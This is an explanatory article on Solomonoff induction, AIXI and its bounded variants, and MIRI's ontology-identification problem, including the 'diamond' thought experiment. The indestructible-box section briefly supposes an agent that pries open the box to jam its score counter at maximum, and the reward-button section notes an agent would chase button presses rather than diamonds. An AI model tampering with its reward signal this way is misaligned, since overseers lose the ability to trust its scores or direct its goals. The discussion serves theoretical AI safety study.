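# Brute-force induction over Turing machines, and why its world-models cannot be inspected

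## What is brute-force induction, and what was it meant to show?

Brute-force induction predicts a stream of observations by trying every computer program up to some length as its possible source. It discards the programs whose output contradicts the observations so far, then predicts by a weighted vote among the rest, with shorter programs counting for more. With an added rule for choosing actions, the method becomes a design for an agent that seeks high reward in whatever environment it meets. No computer could run it on anything but toy problems, but theorists study it because it gives an exact account of what unlimited computing power would make possible.

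Brute-force induction uses each surviving program only to make predictions, and it does not seem to provide a way to inspect the program's model of the world. One of these programs might contain a faithful simulation of a room with a diamond ring in it, but the method makes no use of that fact, and no known general procedure would find the ring.

### Programs as hypotheses

These programs are Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time and then moves to a neighbouring symbol or halts, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest picturing an ordinary computer whose memory can grow as needed. Every serious attempt to define a "fixed procedure" has described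 the same class of tasks, the ones a Turing machine can carry out.

Some Turing machines, called universal machines, can imitate all the others. A universal machine takes a coded description of another machine as part of its input and then behaves as that machine would. When a desktop computer runs a program, the computer is the universal machine and the program is the description of the machine to imitate. Listing every Turing machine therefore amounts to listing every program, which can be done mechanically by writing programs as strings of bits, shortest first.

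Treating a program as a hypothesis means supposing that it produces everything the agent observes. Suppose the first ten bits are 0101010101. A program that prints 0 forever fails at the second bit, while one that prints 01 forever fits. A longer program that prints 01 five times and then 0 forever also fits, and the outputs of these two programs first differ at the twelfth bit. Hypotheses can also be much longer and more complex. For example, a program could simulate a solar system with a telescope in it and print the readings of the telescope's camera. The method tests this program the same way as the others, by comparing printed bits with received bits.

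Rathmanner and Hutter argue that such programs cover essentially any environment known to science, since scientific models consist of precise rules. They add that the machine needs a source of random bits to cover quantum mechanics. Nate Soares is more cautious in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). He grants that current particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but notes that the world looked Newtonian to earlier scientists and that today's theories may also turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

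"Brute force" means that the search goes through every program, without using any insight into the subject to guess which ones look promising. The number of candidates doubles with every added bit. At 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, there are more programs than atoms in the observable universe, but this is not an objection for the theory's purpose.

### From prediction to action

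Ray Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as the problem of continuing a very long sequence of symbols. He based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. The paper gave few rigorous results, but a 1978 proof showed that the predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, writes that a single universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, but that this distribution is uncomputable.

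Solomonoff's scheme makes predictions but does not choose actions. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with decision theory in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Decision theory could already identify the best action for an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment. For cases where those probabilities are unknown, Hutter replaced them with the universal distribution. The resulting ideal agent, now known as AIXI, receives an observation and a numerical reward at each step and acts to maximize its total future reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, while granting that it is closer to a definition than to an algorithm.

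Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same construction for a different purpose. MIRI studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and Soares's essay *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, July 2015) explained how the institute chose its research problems. Researchers greatly simplified the task of building a safe AI by assuming unlimited computing power and a very simple goal, then looked for what they still could not do. Brute-force induction was at the limit of what they understood, and Soares was interested in the problems just beyond it.

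### The diamond and the indestructible box

How would one program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible? Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. There are no restrictions on how the computer gets the carbon or what it takes apart in the process.

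The odd goal was chosen deliberately, because diamond can be defined in one line. Human welfare is hard to define, so if programmers failed to give a computer that goal, they could not tell whether the definition or some other difficulty was to blame. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a reference article on the same puzzle, simplifies the problem further, for example by assuming that the agent meets no other agents like itself. Even so, Soares wrote in 2015 that nobody knew how to program a computer to pursue the diamond goal, with any amount of hardware.

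Other tasks that sound at least as hard do have a brute-force solution. Suppose a box repeatedly displays a picture and some questions about it, waits for answers, and scores them for accuracy, and suppose nothing can break the box. Soares argues in the MIRI essay that we know how to write a program that becomes very good at answering. The program treats each Turing machine, up to some limit of complexity, as a hypothesis about the box and keeps those that agree with what the box has done so far. It then runs the remaining machines forward to predict the score for each possible course of action, giving simpler machines more weight, and takes the course with the best predicted score. The same program would work for a box that displays conversations and asks about those, and its author never has to specify what a picture or a sentence is.

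The box is stipulated to be indestructible because the program only compares scores. If the program could score higher by prying the box open and jamming its counter at the maximum than by giving honest answers, an exhaustive search would find and select that plan. Soares had a real precedent for this kind of search producing unintended solutions. In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and one of its solutions used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver that amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

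It does not help with diamond, though. To see why, Soares splits the work of an agent into three steps:

1. Model the world: use percepts to refine some internal representation of it.
2. Predict what would happen under various plans.
3. Rank the predicted futures and carry out a plan that leads to a good one.

Soares admits that no real agent would keep these steps so separate, if only because it would waste effort predicting obviously bad futures. But the sketch shows how the two tasks differ. In the box task, ranking means comparing numbers that each hypothesis prints as part of its output, while in the diamond task it means looking inside each predicted future and estimating how much diamond is there. The diamond task therefore needs a modelling step that produces something the agent can inspect, and brute-force induction produces programs that one can run but not, in Soares's words, "peek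 inside".

A *world-model* is whatever an agent uses to predict what its actions will lead to. This includes models that nobody deliberately built. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The *ontology* of a world-model is the set of kinds of things it is built from, such as atoms or quantum fields. A hypothesis is *opaque* if its outputs are usable but its internal states have no known meaning. A world-model is *inspectable* if a known procedure can find and count the objects represented in it.

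Anyone running a Turing machine can read every symbol on its tape at every step. The machine is opaque because there is no key for working out which symbols, if any, stand for carbon. Hutter's own description of AIXI is consistent with Soares's on this point, though Hutter does not present it as a defect. He describes AIXI's knowledge of the world as consisting of short programs, and says "any *ontology* is implicit in these programs."

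An obvious workaround is to turn the diamond goal back into a score. A supervisor could press a button whenever the machine does something that seems useful for making diamonds, and the programmers, who know which part of the percept carries the reward, could program the machine to maximise that reward. Soares accepts that this is much easier than building an inspectable world-model. But the machine would then pursue button presses, which depend on what a person believes about diamonds. Soares doubts that good behaviour in a highly intelligent system will always reduce to maximising a signal that a much less intelligent supervisor controls.

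Labelling the carbon atoms once would not be enough either, because a machine that learns will revise its model of physics. It may start with atoms as basic objects and later find that a model of protons, neutrons and electrons predicts better. The label then refers to nothing in the new model, although the amount of diamond in the world has not changed. In Soares's account, people begin in the middle, with things like rocks and other people, and add lower levels as they learn, without ever being sure that they have reached the lowest. Soares could not say what data structure would let a program do the same. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, had already named this problem *ontology identification*: given a goal stated in one ontology and a world-model, find the things in the model that the goal refers to. They also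 asked which types of world-model allow this, which leaves open the possibility that arbitrary Turing machines do not.

The conclusion is about what was not known in 2015, and Soares's wording is "not yet". The essay does not prove that an inspectable form of brute-force induction is impossible. Soares also held that the prediction and ranking steps, like modelling, lacked a brute-force solution for a goal of this kind.

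### Solvable in principle, or not even that

Soares uses this contrast to roughly divide the open problems of AI into two kinds. Some have a known brute-force solution but no practical one. Soares's examples were computer vision and language processing, and most of the field, including deep learning, worked on problems like these. Others, such as making diamond, lack even a brute-force solution. More hardware makes the first kind feasible to solve but doesn't help with the second, because nobody knows what program the hardware should run.

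Soares illustrates the division with the history of chess. In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that its owner, Johann Maelzel, had exhibited in Richmond a few weeks before. Poe argued that gears can carry out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows inevitably from the data. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", he wrote (quoted in History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*), and the opponent's choices also interrupt the sequence. Poe concluded that a mind must be directing the Turk. He was right, since a human player sat inside, but his general argument was wrong.

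Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a machine could find the best move in any position. It would list every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game must end, because the rules make it a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine would mark each ending as a win, a loss or a draw, and work backwards to find the best move. This method represents the opponent's freedom to choose, which Poe thought ruled out a mechanical player, as branches in a tree. Shannon then showed that the method was useless as it stood. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position and games of about forty moves a side, there are some 10^120 lines of play, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He proposed instead to cut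 the tree off after a few moves and score the positions there by a rule of thumb, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five.

Poe also argued in the same Southern Literary Messenger article that a true machine would never lose, because the principle that lets it win one game would let it win all of them. Shannon called this a non sequitur. The argument overlooks the difference between what a method could do with unlimited time and what a machine using that method can do in an afternoon. Searching the whole game tree gives perfect play, but a machine that has to stop early isn't guaranteed to play perfectly.

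Soares counts another forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion. Deep Blue never computed a full game tree, but its designers knew what they were approximating. Soares argues that someone with only Poe's understanding would not have been ready to start on a practical chess program, and that people who want a machine to pursue goals about the world are in Poe's position. One success is not much evidence for a rule about research, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory. They base their case on safety, arguing that some of the theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. Several readers of the online crosspost of *MIRI's Approach* rejected even this argument, because they thought that assuming unlimited computing power draws attention to the wrong problems.

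The chess analogy also leaves out an advantage that Shannon had. He chose how the machine would represent the board, with 1 for a white pawn, up to 6 for the white king, and negative numbers for Black. A chess program can find the king because its programmer decided beforehand which number means king. Brute-force induction finds its programs by search, and they come with no explanation of what their symbols represent. We therefore need to explain how the search works and what it can guarantee. We also need to explain why even unlimited computing power wouldn't let someone interpret the programs it finds, and whether anything else would.

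## How are programs weighted and tested against observations?

The agent's observations form a growing string of bits, and each percept (one unit of input) adds bits to the end. A hypothesis can be a program that prints such a string or one that gives a probability for each possible next bit. To combine the hypotheses into a prediction, the method needs a starting weight for every program and a rule for changing the weights as bits arrive.

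### The starting weights

An n-bit program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 5-bit program starts with 1/32 and an 8-bit program with 1/256. This starting weight is the *simplicity prior*, which many authors call the Solomonoff prior.

The weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The theory therefore requires the set of programs to be *prefix-free*, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Ordinary numerals are not prefix-free, because 1 is the beginning of 10, but they become so if one writes an asterisk after each of them. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives this example, and also a code in which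 0, 10, 110 and 111 stand for A, B, C and D. Someone reading 0111010110 from left to right can split it only as ADABC, and knows that a letter has ended as soon as its last bit arrives. The bits of a prefix-free program likewise mark where the program stops.

Kraft's inequality states that the weights of a prefix-free set add up to at most 1. In the proof, each program corresponds to a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, containing the numbers whose binary expansion begins with "0." followed by the program. The program 10, for example, covers the numbers that begin 0.10, which run from 1/2 to 3/4. In general, a program of n bits covers a stretch of length 2^(−n). Two stretches can overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix-free set. The stretches therefore fit on the line without overlapping, so their lengths total at most 1. The four codewords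 for A, B, C and D fill the line exactly, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

Rathmanner and Hutter justify halving a program's weight for each additional bit with an argument about random input. If each bit on the input tape of a universal machine is chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance that the tape begins with a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), which is the program's weight. Shorter programs come up more often because they fix fewer bits of the tape. Among all 20-bit tapes, 32,768 begin with a given 5-bit program, but only 64 begin with a given 14-bit program.

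### Three programs and the string 010101

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and we have three programs. Their lengths are invented, and the table gives each weight as a multiple of the smallest, 2^(−14).

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Weight after 010101 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print zeros forever | 5 bits | 512 | 0 | none |
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 8 bits | 64 | 64 | 0 |
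| Alternate for six bits, then print ones forever | 14 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three programs print 0 first, so the first bit rules none of them out. The second bit is a 1, which permanently rules out "print zeros", even though it began with almost 89% of the weight. The next four bits match both remaining programs. Their outputs differ at the seventh bit, where "alternate" prints 0 and has 64 of the 65 remaining units of weight, so the method predicts a 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%.

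The last two programs both fit the data perfectly, so only their lengths distinguish them. The 14-bit program is longer because it has to specify when to switch, and some switching points take fewer bits to specify than others. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that, as a result, the method gives a zero slightly more probability after 1,000,000 ones in a row than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description. Both probabilities are negligible.

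The general formulas do the same thing for any list of programs. Write w(p) for the starting weight of a program p, and p(x) for the probability that p gives to a string x. If p is deterministic, p(x) is 1 when the output of p begins with x, and 0 otherwise. The *mixture*, for which the usual symbol is the Greek letter ξ, is the weighted average over all programs:

ξ(x) = Σ w(p) · p(x)

After the data x, the probability that the next bit is b is

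ξ(b | x) = ξ(xb) / ξ(x)

where xb means x with b added at the end. In the example, ξ(010101) is 65 units, ξ(0101010) is 64 units, and their ratio is 64/65.

After each observed bit, the method multiplies a probabilistic program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. A probabilistic program is rarely eliminated this way, while a deterministic program is removed when its multiplier is 0. Suppose a fourth program, 6 bits long, gives probability 1/2 to every bit, like a fair coin. It starts with 256 units, which six bits of data reduce to 4 by halving each time. The total is now 69 units. The coin program puts half of its 4 units on a 0, so the probability that the next bit is 0 falls to 66/69, or about 95.7%.

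Using only deterministic programs gives nearly the same predictions. The deterministic counterpart of the coin program copies the rest of its input to the output. To print 010101, it needs a 6-bit instruction followed by those six bits, which makes 12 bits and a weight of 2^(−12), again 4 units. Rathmanner and Hutter report that, in general, the mixture over probabilistic programs and the sum over deterministic ones agree up to a constant factor.

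### What the mixture guarantees

Theorists often score a predictor by its *log loss*. If the predictor gave probability q to the bit that occurred, its loss is −log2 q bits. The loss is 0 bits if q was 1, 1 bit if q was 1/2, and 10 bits if q was 1/1024. The losses over a string x add up to −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

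On any string, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program p by at most the length of p in bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, both prove this in a few lines. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−length of p) · p(x)

Taking −log2 of both sides turns the inequality round:

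−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 p(x) + length of p

The left side is the mixture's loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of p. The proof requires no assumptions about where x came from or how long it is. If a program predicts a billion bits perfectly, the mixture's total loss over those bits is at most the program's length.

In the example with three programs, suppose that the seventh bit is 0 and the alternation then continues forever. The program "alternate" loses nothing, and the bound allows the mixture to lose up to 8 bits. If the list contains only these three programs and their weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the mixture loses about 3.17 bits. It loses 3.15 bits at the second bit, where most of the weight was on "print zeros", and 0.02 at the seventh.

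The number of mistakes is also limited when the programs are deterministic. If the method always predicts the bit with more weight behind it, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because that weight was on the wrong bit. The total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the weight of a program that is always right, which is 2^(−8) for "alternate". The method can therefore make at most eight mistakes in total. For a string x, the best bound of this kind uses the shortest program that prints x, whose length is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x.

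The guarantee is weak when the right program is long. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m mistakes. A simulation of a solar system with a telescope in it might take millions of bits to write down, and the bound then allows millions of mistakes before the predictions become reliable. The bound on future errors can be much smaller, however. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes about a million bits to specify. The overall bound allows about a million errors, but after the picture has appeared once, a separate bound on future errors becomes very small, because a short program can produce the rest by copying what has already arrived.

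All of these results are about prediction. The proof uses only a program's length and the probabilities it gives to strings of observations, not how it computes them. If a program contains a simulated planet, whether that planet exists does not in itself affect the mixture's score. Two programs that always print the same bits keep their starting ratio of weights forever. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, writing that for someone who only wants to make good decisions, "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance". That is reasonable for Soares's box, but the diamond goal depends on the models.

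### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose a different universal machine has a built-in instruction for "alternate for six bits, then print ones", so that this program takes only 5 bits, while "alternate forever" takes 14. After the same data, 010101, the weights now favor the program that switches to ones by 512 to 1, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is 1/513.

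Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Something is "grue" if it has already been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next one. The green hypothesis is shorter in an ordinary programming language, but it may not be in a language that treats "grue" as basic. Neth calls the machines behind such languages "gruesome".

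The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. If switching machines requires an interpreter of c bits, every program for the old machine can run on the new one with at most c extra bits. A string's Kolmogorov complexity therefore rises by at most c bits, and c is the same for all strings. The loss bound also grows by at most c bits, which is negligible per bit for long enough sequences.

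This does not help much with any particular string, because c can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg explains that for any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, the difference can be made as large as one likes by choosing the machines. Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for every string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance, since such a machine would need the string built into it, and they propose to allow only "natural" machines. A machine might count as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but nobody has agreed on one, and they admit that choosing the most natural one would be circular. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, makes the same objection and describes Markus Müller's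 work as a remarkable but unsuccessful attempt to single out natural machines mathematically.

Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid choosing one. The average needs weights for the machines, and Young proves that any such average equals the ordinary mixture for some universal machine. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing a machine.

Defenders of the method can reply that the choice of machine matters less as data come in. In the example, a seventh bit of 0 removes the program that switches to ones, and both machines then agree that the alternation will continue. Neth shows that the predictions of the mixtures for any two universal machines converge "almost surely", meaning except on a set of sequences with probability zero. Sterkenburg adds that every pair of these mixtures has some sequences on which their predictions never converge. Long-run convergence also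 gives no reason to trust one machine over another today. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem is possible for agents that act as well as predict, so a bad choice of machine can do lasting damage in their case.

### What no computer can do, and what a cut-off changes

Even with the machine fixed, nobody can compute the mixture exactly. Computing ξ(x) requires knowing which programs print x. A program that has printed nothing for a long time might still print x later, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. No procedure can list exactly the programs that keep printing forever either, so the theory also includes programs that stop. As a result, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to slightly less than 1.

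We can approximate ξ(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints x. This estimate never falls. A prediction is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such quantities, and the ratio can rise or fall as both estimates rise. The estimates of a prediction do converge, but Sterkenburg shows that they need not get closer at each step, and there is no way to know how far off the current one is.

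A smarter method of calculation would not get round this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963, in an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and build a sequence to defeat it:

1. Write down a 0.
2. Compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, given the sequence so far.
3. If that probability is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise, write a 0.
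4. Go back to step 2.

The predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that comes, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step from the second onwards. A program that contains a copy of the predictor and follows these four steps prints the same sequence without any loss. The difference between their losses grows without limit, so no computable predictor can have a fixed loss bound against every program. The mixture does have such a bound, so it cannot be computable.

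Sterkenburg argues that anyone who acts on an approximate value of the mixture has to decide when to stop approximating. If a computable rule makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule could make the decision, the method was not really usable.

Soares's program for the box limited the complexity of the programs it tried, so it did not use the full mixture. With one limit on program length and another on the number of steps a program may take per bit, the list is finite, and a computer could in principle work through all of it, though this would take an enormous amount of time. The proof of the loss bound still works unchanged for every program on the list, but the bound is no longer guaranteed for the programs left out. Putnam's construction always yields one of the omitted programs, because the loss bound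 prevents any program on the list from defeating the cut-off mixture.

A cut-off also makes it possible for every program to fail. If the three programs in the table were the whole list and the data began with a 1, all three would drop out. ξ(x) would be 0, and the formula for the next bit would divide 0 by 0. This cannot happen with the full mixture, since some program outputs exactly the bits seen so far. The easiest fix is to add the coin program, which never drops out. But if it is the only program left, every prediction is fifty-fifty, whatever the data.

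Programs that leave some probability for error do much better. Suppose a program assigns 99% probability to its predicted bit each time and is wrong ten times in a thousand. It loses about 81 bits over those thousand predictions, while the coin program loses 1,000. So when the world is too complicated for any program on the list to describe exactly, most of the weight tends to go to programs that are roughly right, and the guarantee compares the mixture only with the best of those.

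The limit can be gradual. Rathmanner and Hutter describe Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the time raises the measure as much as adding one bit to the program. The measure keeps rising for a program that runs on without printing anything, until the search can give up on it.

Neth argues that these compromises undo the usual defence of the choice of machine, which is that mixtures based on different machines converge in their predictions. Because the mixtures are not computable, defenders propose approximating them, but two computable approximations need not converge. Each assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and they may rule out different ones. If they do, a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that at least one must assign positive probability to ending up in maximal disagreement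 with the other, given the same evidence. One could require both approximations to rule out the same sequences, but this would be an assumption about the world of the kind the method was supposed to avoid.

### Is it simplicity that does the work?

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. The simplicity prior looks like a mathematical version of it, but it remains disputed whether the loss bound proves that the maxim works.

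A learner needs some preference among hypotheses. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Someone sees it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged and so turns 0 into 0. But 19^16 functions fit these three observations, and 19^15 of them turn 0 into any given number. If all functions start with equal weight, the observations don't make any output for 0 more likely than another. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because the same counting applies to a series of problems.

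Rathmanner and Hutter consider it absurd to weight everything equally in this way, because the world is so obviously full of structure. For example, compression programs that look for repeating patterns work particularly well on pictures of natural scenery. Rathmanner and Hutter also rely on the coin-tossing argument, which starts with no preference between programs but leads to greater weight for short ones. They see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

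Sterkenburg answers that simplicity plays no part in the guarantee. In the proof, 2^(−length of p) is just a positive number in front of p(x). With any other positive weights w(p) that add up to at most 1, the same two lines show that the mixture's extra loss is at most −log2 w(p). The property that matters is *dominance*, which means that the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any program on the list gives it. Sterkenburg also points out that a biased coin on the input tape can define exactly the same family of mixtures, without the neat link between weight and length. And any predictor favours simplicity in some sense, since one can always invent a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor gives high probability.

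Sterkenburg seems to be right about the guarantee, and readers can check the claim against the proof. The theorem gives no reason to favour short programs, though that doesn't make favouring them a mistake. A very weak form of Occam's razor follows from requiring the weights to add up to at most 1. No more than a thousand programs can then have a weight of 1/1000 or higher, so in an infinite list almost all of the long programs must have tiny weights. But someone could still favour longer programs over shorter ones up to a length of a billion bits, and let the weights decline only after that. The coin-tossing argument gives a much more definite preference, but it assumes the fair coin and the choice of machine.

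In more recent work, Hutter gives up part of the older position. Ebtekar and colleagues list Sterkenburg among the critics of the earlier view and concede that one can read any prior as a preference for simplicity. They propose favouring accessible programs instead, meaning those that are short for someone who can already use all the information at hand. They illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*, which is long when written out in full. Someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

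A machine must still be chosen, but this gives the choice a meaning, because the machine now represents the information the predictor starts with. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a matching bound, which says that another predictor can outperform theirs only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. A program containing next year's sporting results would easily outperform theirs, but nobody today could write that program except by luck.

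## How are actions chosen, and what does the computation cost?

A predictor's guesses have no effect on what it observes next. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, gives the example of planets moving across the sky and contrasts it with chess, where each move changes the positions that follow. To handle cases like chess, a hypothesis has to be a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward.

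*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other. The agent reads the percept, and the next cycle begins. Each machine also has a work tape that the other machine cannot read or change.

A program now survives only if, given the actions the agent has taken so far, it returns exactly the percepts the agent has received. Its weight is still 2 to the power of minus its length. Each surviving program also predicts percepts for actions the agent has not tried, and no observation has tested those predictions directly. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, points out that the mixture's predictions are guaranteed to converge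 to the true probabilities only along the history that actually occurs.

### The planning formula

Write yₖ for the action in cycle k, xₖ for the percept that follows it, and rₖ for the reward in that percept. AIXI's action in cycle k is

yₖ = arg max_{yₖ} Σ_{xₖ} max_{yₖ₊₁} Σ_{xₖ₊₁} … max_{yₘ} Σ_{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(xₖ…xₘ | history, yₖ…yₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the mixture's probability for one series of future percepts, given the history so far and one series of future actions. The bracket before it is the total reward in that future. Each Σ adds up the results for all the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for one cycle. The braces show which action or percept varies. The "arg" at the front means that the result is the best action, not its expected reward.

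The agent plans through cycle m, so its *horizon*, the number of cycles it looks ahead, is h = m − k + 1. The theory does not fix this number. Hutter sees some appeal in a horizon that grows with the agent's age, since people of age k rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead. But he is uneasy about building in any such limit.

Suppose two programs are still consistent with the agent's history and two cycles remain. In each cycle the agent pulls a left or a right lever, and the percept is only the reward it receives.

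| Hypothesis | Length | Share of the weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 2/3 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 11 bits | 1/3 | 5 | 12 |

If only one cycle remained, the left lever would be better, because it always gives a reward of 5 while the right lever gives 12 × 1/3 = 4 on average. With two cycles, an agent that starts with the left lever receives 5 and learns nothing, since both programs predicted 5. With one cycle left, it pulls left again and ends with a total of 10.

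An agent that starts with the right lever finds out which program is correct. With probability 2/3 it receives nothing, which eliminates B, and it then pulls left for a total of 5. With probability 1/3 it receives 12, which eliminates A, and it pulls right again for a total of 24. The average is (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 24), or about 11.3, so AIXI starts with the right lever.

Each max is inside the sum before it because the agent will have seen the first percept when it chooses the second action. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could get at most 10 on average, by pulling left twice. The order of max and sum therefore gives experiments a value without a separate rule for exploring. As in prediction, the formula uses only the numbers the two programs return.

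AIXI has a weaker guarantee than the predictor. Hutter shows why with a pair of environments. In one, taking action 1 first leads to a reward in every later cycle and taking action 0 first leads to none, while in the other the effects are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it gets nothing in one of the two, so no agent can come close to the best possible reward in both. Hutter instead proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not favour AIXI over an agent that acts at random.

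### The cost of a bounded mixture

AIXI is uncomputable because the mixture is, but the same kind of cut-off gives a computable version. The *bounded mixture agent* keeps AIXI's planning formula but uses only environment programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to compute an answer. It is close to the agent Soares described for the indestructible box.

Hutter calculates that each action then takes on the order of |Y|^h · |X|^h · 2^l · t steps, where |Y| is the number of possible actions and |X| is the number of possible percepts. The product |Y|^h · |X|^h is the number of possible futures over h cycles, 2^l is the number of programs, and t is the time each program may take.

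Suppose there are only two actions and two percepts, the agent looks ten cycles ahead, and programs can have up to 100 bits. There are then 4^10 futures, or about a million, and 2^100 programs. The product is 2^120, so choosing one action takes about 1.3 × 10^36 × t steps. A computer that carried out 10^18 steps a second would need about 42 billion years to do this, even if t were 1.

As percepts get larger, planning soon takes more computation than the search for hypotheses. If a percept has 16 bits instead of one, the factor |X|^h alone rises to 2^160, far more than the number of programs. Hutter has in mind agents that receive video camera images, each with many thousands of bits.

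Hutter rejects this agent because matching a brute-force planner is a poor standard, not because these numbers are large. The agent takes about 2^l times as much computation as a planner that already knows the right environment program and goes through every future, so it can match that planner. But in chess, for example, a brute-force search that stops after a reasonable time plays very badly. The limit on running time also excludes some important environments, such as those with strong opponents or complicated chemistry. In pure prediction, the agent looks only one cycle ahead, so the problem with planning disappears.

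### AIXItl searches for policies

Hutter's next design, AIXItl, searches over policies instead of environments. A policy is a program that reads the history and outputs the next action. Any agent that a computer can run is a policy of some length, including agents that don't plan by brute force, such as a good chess program that uses shortcuts.

The difficulty is in telling which policy is best. Ideally, one would compare their *values*, where the value of a policy is the future reward that the mixture over all computable environments predicts for someone who follows it. Values are uncomputable, so Hutter requires each policy to output a number along with its action, as an estimate of its own value. This number is the policy's *claim*. A bad policy could win by always outputting an enormous claim, so AIXItl admits only policies for which there is a proof that the claim never exceeds the value,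 whatever the history. The algorithm has three limits: l for the length of a policy, t for its running time per cycle, and l_P for the length of a proof. It works as follows:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and read each one as a possible proof in a fixed system of logic.
2. Keep the policies for which one of these strings proves that the claim never exceeds the value, and discard those longer than l bits.
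3. In each cycle, run all the remaining policies on the history so far. If one has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

Rewards cannot be negative in this design, so a claim of 0 never overstates a policy's value. Suppose three policies remain, with claims of 0, 3 and 7 and true values of 8, 12 and 9. AIXItl compares only the claims, so it follows the third policy, even though the second would earn more.

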